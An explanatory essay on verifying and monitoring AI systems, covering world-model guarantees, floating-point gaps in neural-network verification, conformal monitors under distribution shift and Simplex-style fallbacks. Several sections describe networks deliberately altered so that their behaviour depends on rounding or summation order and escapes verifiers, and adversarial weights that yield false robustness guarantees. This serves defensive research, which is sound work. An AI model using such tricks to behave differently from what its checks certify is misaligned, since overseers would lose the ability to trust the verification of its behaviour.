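Dalrymple, Seshia, Wing and colleagues want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee. It would consist of a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how far the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. The verifier could produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

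Human behaviour is hard to predict, so the world model may describe a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to check. For example, the model may assume only that a pedestrian can run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. It does not have to represent the pedestrian's psychology, and conclusions drawn from it hold for any pedestrian who stays within that speed.

The model could still be wrong. If this happens with probability at most ε per step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

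(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over an hour at one step per second, an ε of one in a million gives a guarantee of 99.6 per cent, and an ε of one in a thousand gives 2.7 per cent. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

Ammann's essay answers several critics, including Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Their main objection is that a proof applies to a model, and nobody can build a good enough model of the things that matter most. Dickson again uses the example of the DNA synthesis machine. He argues that to prove a new virus harmless, scientists would have to simulate an entire human body molecule by molecule. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology and adds that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does.

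Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model but replies that the model doesn't have to be complete. For example, a model can correctly show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists could examine every pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, they don't need to simulate the rest of the body. Ammann concedes that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system built on it is too hard for current technology.

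This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it leaves open whether anyone can build a model cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the essay, calls the claim that this is feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration project. The pedestrian model shows the difficulty on a small scale. After three seconds of fog, it can't exclude a pedestrian within 10 metres, and if it allows for a child hiding behind any parked van, the car can hardly drive down a street with parked vans.

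Another commenter thought it unfair to demand results less than a year after the 2024 paper. That was reasonable then, but the defence weakens with every year that passes without a demonstration. Ammann expects AI to speed up the work and mentions that the share of problems solved on miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26 to 63 per cent within a year. Such progress helps the verifier, but it doesn't show that a world model is true.

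Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring for signs during operation that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup system if they appear, because a car can't just turn off its controller in traffic. Such monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea, but goes too far in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless. However, the monitor has the same problem as the fogged camera. The child behind the van makes the model of the street false without changing any observations, so neither the proof nor the monitor provides protection.

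Ammann describes a design that relies less on long predictions. An advanced controller may act only while a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier need only predict about two steps ahead. Each proof then depends less on the model, although the chances of an error still add up over a long run.

The two sides are closer on where the method applies. Ammann recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains, and doesn't consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds also associates it with well-understood, closed domains. He objects that advocates cite these domains to show that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it is important.

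Several of these disagreements are about facts, and experiments could help to settle them:

| Point in dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether a model of a physical system can be reliably true | Publish the model's bounds in advance and count how often reality leaves them |
| Whether such a model is precise enough to be useful | Compare how much work the system does with and without the verifier's restrictions |
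| Whether the protein test rules out infection | Apply it to known viruses. One human virus that passes would refute it, and the share of harmless sequences it rejects would show its cost |
| Whether a monitor can detect a wrong model in time | Violate the model's assumptions on purpose and count how often the backup system takes over while it can still help |

The experiment on the model's bounds would need about three million independent steps without a breach to support an ε below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. At one step per second this takes five weeks, but successive seconds are far from independent, and data collected over five weeks in summer provide no evidence about icy conditions.

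## Does the assurance still hold after deployment?

A deployed system and its surroundings can differ from what was analyzed. The road may be icy, the processor may add numbers in a different order, the camera may capture scenes unlike any that were recorded, and the manufacturer may replace the network. Each change undermines different evidence. Even a monitor that still works correctly is useful only if its alarm leaves enough time to act.

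### The order of additions

Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, so beyond 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) it can represent only every second whole number. The exact sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ is 1, but a computer's answer depends on where it starts:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2⁵³.
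- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits that sum among many parallel units. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations even when their results vary between runs or devices, attributes the variation to reordered sums, merged operations and scheduling. Software that always gives the same result exists, but it is slower and takes more engineering effort.

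Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if the bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound.

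The three-term sum shows how this happens. A verifier that uses intervals rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up:

| Order used by the verifier | Verifier's interval | Contains the exact sum, 1? | Contains the other possible result, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 1 to 1 | yes | no |
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 to 2 | yes | yes |

If the verifier adds in the first order and the deployed program adds in the second, the program's output lies outside the proven bounds. Szász and colleagues show that such cases exist for any fixed rounding mode of standard floating-point arithmetic if the deployed program may add the numbers in any order. More elaborate bound-propagation methods have the same weakness. A verifier could look for the order that gives the most extreme result, but sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find it, and the researchers suspect the search is NP-hard.

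They also tested real verification tools on a digit-recognition network that they had altered so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its additions. One version labelled 98.11 per cent of the test digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when it handled one at a time. All ten verifier set-ups detected the easiest order-dependent alteration, four detected a harder one, and none detected the hardest one or the alterations that depended on precision. The hardest alteration never took effect in the eight environments the researchers tried, so the behaviour the verifiers missed in that case was possible but not observed.

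### How much rounding matters for an honest network

These networks were designed to deceive verifiers, as were some of those in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), which had already defeated two verifiers. A manufacturer that trains its own network needs to know how often rounding invalidates a proof when nobody intends it to.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic on three ordinary image classifiers. The certifier guarantees that no change to an image up to a chosen size alters its label. Murray found false guarantees only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the sizes people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search starting from the test images found none. However, when an adversary chose weights that amplify rounding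 errors, the search refuted 24, 204 and 370 guarantees on the three data sets, while each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

Rounding therefore seems a small risk compared with fog or a badly chosen specification when the manufacturer has trained the network in-house in the usual 32-bit format. The risk is much larger when the weights come from an untrusted supplier.

Murray also offers a remedy. Let m be the lead of the chosen label over a rival in the network's computed scores, ε the largest allowed change to the image, and L a bound on how fast the lead can shrink. With exact arithmetic, the label is safe if m exceeds Lε. The new check requires

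m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the original image and E₂ bounds it on any changed image. If m is 2.0, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, exact arithmetic leaves a reserve of 0.5. Two rounding bounds of 0.1 each reduce this to 0.3, which still passes, but two bounds of 0.3 would make the check fail. These bounds hold whatever the order of the additions, so the check avoids the problem in the three-term sum.

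The table shows the share of test inputs for which the certifier could give a guarantee. The last column shows the results when a second run of the network in double precision tightens the rounding bounds before deployment.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
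| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the inputs, which are very large compared with the changes the guarantee covers. The size of the network isn't the cause, because a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 points. The method handles only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU, and it certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit limitation is serious because specialised chips often use 16 or even 8 bits.

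Another approach is to verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) translates networks into C and checks them with tools made for ordinary software. These tools can find faults that an analysis assuming exact arithmetic would miss. For example, the activation function x / (|x| + 1) should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for an x that is 0.000003 larger.

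The tools are far from ready for whole networks. On 912 problems with known answers, eight tools averaged 11 per cent right verdicts and 3 per cent wrong ones. They averaged 42 per cent right on single layers with at most ten values, but only 3 per cent on networks that control simulated vehicles and similar systems. One tool, ESBMC, solved 162 problems and got none wrong. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

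Manino and colleagues also tested networks that nobody designed to deceive. They translated 208 problems for which other verifiers had found a counterexample, and in two of them the counterexample no longer worked in the C program. Even a correct proof about the C program covers only that implementation, so such a proof suits a small controller that runs the same code for years better than a model on a shared graphics processor.

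### When the data change

Statistical methods avoid the rounding problem if engineers measure errors on the deployed hardware and software. But they assume that the future resembles the recordings. Suppose a monitor uses an error bound of 1.7 metres, calculated from dry runs, and 5 per cent of dry runs exceed it. If 25 per cent of wet runs exceed it and 40 per cent of runs at a new airport are wet, the rate in operation is

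0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%

and nothing in the calibration data reveals this. A confusion matrix has the same weakness, as the difference between TaxiNet's bright and dark images showed. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traditional learning theory assumes a single, unchanging distribution and breaks down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

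Some conformal monitors tolerate a limited shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) guarantees that, if the distance between the distributions of runs before and after deployment is at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − d the true satisfaction margin is no lower than the predicted margin minus an enlarged bound. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of robots, such as a drone swarm in which one drone turns hostile.

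The method accepts several measures of distance. The easiest to calculate with is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If an error exceeds the bound with probability at most d − ε during calibration, it does so with probability at most d after a shift of size ε. Engineers who want 5 per cent in operation must therefore calibrate for 5 per cent minus ε:

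| Tolerated shift ε | Error rate to calibrate for | Error to use as the bound, out of 199 | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 190th smallest | 19 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 194th smallest | 33 |
| 0.04 | 1% | 198th smallest | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0% | no finite bound | none is enough |

A total variation shift of 0.02 is small. It occurs if 2 per cent of runs in operation are of a completely new kind and the rest are like the calibration runs. If the calibration data contain no rain, an airport where it rains in 10 per cent of runs can exceed the last row of the table. This is unavoidable, because without information about the rainy runs, any method has to allow for the possibility that all of them exceed the bound.

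Engineers also have to choose ε, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is often not known exactly in advance. They treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. Estimating it requires runs from the deployed system, which may be scarce at first. Even without an estimate, engineers can run the calculation in reverse to find the largest shift under which a particular certificate would still hold. The monitor in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* also widens its bounds to allow for moderate shifts, so its safety override should trigger earlier.

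The National Academies warn that a single solution made robust to every expected change may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They recommend research on systems that adapt or switch between models. A monitor can also recalibrate during operation if the correct answer becomes available soon enough. For example, a car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds can measure the error two seconds later. Recalibration is harder for TaxiNet, which needs another instrument to check its position estimates. It is also harder for any violation too rare to appear in recent data.

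### Testing a guarantee in a new environment

Before moving a system to a new airport, engineers can collect some data there and check whether the old analysis still applies. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, turn this check into a number. Their method has three steps:

1. From runs in the old environment, they calculate an interval for each of the perception system's error rates, where the TaxiNet analysis used a single value.
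2. A model checker finds the highest probability of failure, β, that any combination of rates within these intervals allows.
3. From runs in the new environment, they calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.

The result guarantees, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system in the new environment satisfies the property with probability at least 1 − β. If γ is 10 per cent and β is 5 per cent, the overall probability of a safe run is at least 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent.

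As an example of the third step, suppose the old interval for one error rate, that of misreading a straight heading, runs from 0 to 10 per cent, and that every rate is equally likely before the new data arrive.

| Images from the new airport | Errors | Probability that the new rate is at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 89% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% |
| 40 | 0 | 99% |

A real model has many error rates, and all of them must lie within their intervals. With ten such rates, each tested on 40 separate images without an error, the probability that all ten do is 87 per cent. Wider intervals make it more likely that the new environment's error rates will fall within them, but they also let the model checker find worse combinations of rates, which raises β.

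Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on "mountain car", a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must build momentum between two hills to reach the top. A network estimates the car's position from pictures, while the controller receives the true speed. They report that the validation step reliably distinguished familiar conditions from shifted ones. Both tasks are much simpler than operating on a runway in changing weather.

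The method needs the true states in the new environment, so somebody would have to measure the aircraft's position at the new airport during the trial. A low score also doesn't prove the system is unsafe there. If an old interval starts above zero, the error rate can fall below it, for instance because the new airport has better light. The engineers would then need a new analysis even though the system had improved. A trial in June is weak evidence of how the system will perform in December, so a team has to decide what counts as a new environment.

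### After an update

A manufacturer can change the environment of the proof without moving the aircraft, simply by installing new weights. Some of the evidence in earlier sections survives this and some doesn't:

| Evidence | After the network's weights change |
|---|---|
| Proof about the network | Lost, unless a further proof limits the difference between the old and new networks |
| Images with known positions | Still valid, but the confusion matrix has to be recomputed |
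| Contract for the brakes that mentions only the network's answer | Still valid |
| Written rules about objects or tool calls | Still valid, but the rate of false alarms may change |
| Monitor that reads the network's neurons | Has to be rebuilt |
| Predicates over a separate, unchanged encoder | Still usable, but thresholds need checking if the system now meets different scenes |
| Conformal bound from runs of the whole system | Needs new runs |

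Engineers can run the new TaxiNet on the same 11,108 labelled images and have a new confusion matrix within minutes or hours. They shouldn't do this too often while adjusting the network, because retraining until the matrix looks good fits the network to those images.

Recordings of the whole control loop are less reusable when the network is replaced, because a new network steers differently, so the aircraft reaches other positions and the camera takes other pictures. A predictor calibrated on the old runs can then have larger errors, even if the predictor itself is unchanged.

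An outdated monitor is also hard to notice. If the new network has the same number of neurons, the old activation monitor will run without an error message, although the meaning of each neuron may have changed. A simple precaution is to store an identifier of the exact weights with each monitor and prevent the system from starting if the network's weights don't match it. A proof may also no longer apply after a change of chip or software library, even if the weights stay the same, because the additions may happen in a different order from the one the proof assumed.

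### Switching in time

A system must respond to problems as well as detect them. In the Simplex arrangement, which resembles the backup design that Ammann describes, a monitor switches between an advanced controller, which may contain learned components, and a simpler fallback that engineers can verify. The advanced controller can be arbitrarily complex, provided that the monitor always switches to the fallback in time for it to keep the system safe.

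This gives a timing condition. Let T be the longest time between one successful check and the moment when the fallback takes effect after the next check fails. It includes the interval between checks, the monitor's computing time and the time needed to switch. The advanced controller may continue only if

every state that the system could reach within T is one from which the fallback can keep it safe

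and the monitor has to check this before the danger is visible in the current state.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback is to brake. At speed v and with a deceleration of b, the car needs v² / (2b) to stop. Before the brakes act, it travels a further vT at constant speed. If it must stop at least Δ from the obstacle, it has to switch while the distance D satisfies

D ≥ vT + v² / (2b) + Δ

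For a speed of 20 metres per second and a Δ of 5 metres, the required distances are:

| Delay T | Dry road, b = 8 m/s² | Wet road, b = 4 m/s² | Dry road, if the car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 40 m | 65 m | 44 m |
| 1 s | 50 m | 75 m | 60 m |
| 2 s | 70 m | 95 m | 93 m |

The last column applies if the monitor can't rule out that a faulty controller will press the accelerator. The car then travels farther before the switch and has to brake from a higher speed.

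If the sensors can first detect the obstacle at 60 metres, the same formula gives a longest acceptable delay of 1.5 seconds on a dry road and 0.25 seconds on a wet one. With a delay of 1 second on a wet road, the car would have to stay below about 17 metres per second (62 kilometres per hour), so limiting the speed can be an alternative to using a faster monitor.

Efforts to reduce false alarms lengthen T. For example, a monitor that waits for a breach to last one second adds 20 metres to every distance in the two constant-speed columns and more than 30 metres to those in the last column. If the car continues at constant speed towards a stationary obstacle, a predictive monitor has to predict the breach at least T + v / (2b) in advance. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, that is 1.75 seconds on a dry road and 3 seconds on a wet one, so a two-second prediction horizon would be adequate only on the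 dry road.

The fallback also depends on assumptions that can fail in deployment. Its proof uses a fixed value for the braking deceleration b, and if that value is 8 metres per second squared, a car on ice will switch to the fallback far too late. The fallback must not depend on the component that has failed. If the monitor has flagged the camera as unreliable, the fallback needs another way to find the edge of the road. The timing condition does not help if the monitor never raises the alarm, as with the pedestrian hidden by fog.

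### When no safe fallback exists

A car can usually stop, but stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be more dangerous than driving on. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Once the system is in such a state, it is too late to switch, so the monitor has to act before the system gets there. For example, a car can wait before a level crossing until there is room on the other side, and a drone can choose a route that always keeps a landing site within reach. These rules make the system less useful, and in dense traffic a car might wait a long time.

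Designers often name a person as the fallback. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car in the example needs 130 metres to stop on a dry road. A driver who has been reading may need longer. Handing over to a person therefore works for a gradual problem, such as thickening fog, but not for a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead.

A payment monitor for a language-model agent rarely needs a fallback, because it can hold the call while checking it. But once the bank has sent the money, it may be impossible to recover. If neither a fallback nor a restriction can keep a system safe, the operator can only accept a measured probability of failure or not use the system for that task.

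### Aviation and automotive guidance

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard practice, describes an arrangement like Simplex called "run-time assurance", which combines a monitor with recovery functions that can take over. It is meant for aircraft with functions too complex for conventional assurance. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for monitoring to check whether inputs stay within the conditions for which the component's performance holds, and for data collection to support safety assessment after approval. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends safety work on AI to cover operation.

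All three concern the process and structure of assurance, and a manufacturer still has to show that its monitor detects the right conditions early enough. The National Academies list several gaps in the methods for showing this. There is no general way to calibrate the uncertainty of complex predictions, such as the future paths of everyone around a car. Verification tools also only work on models that are orders of magnitude smaller than current perception models.
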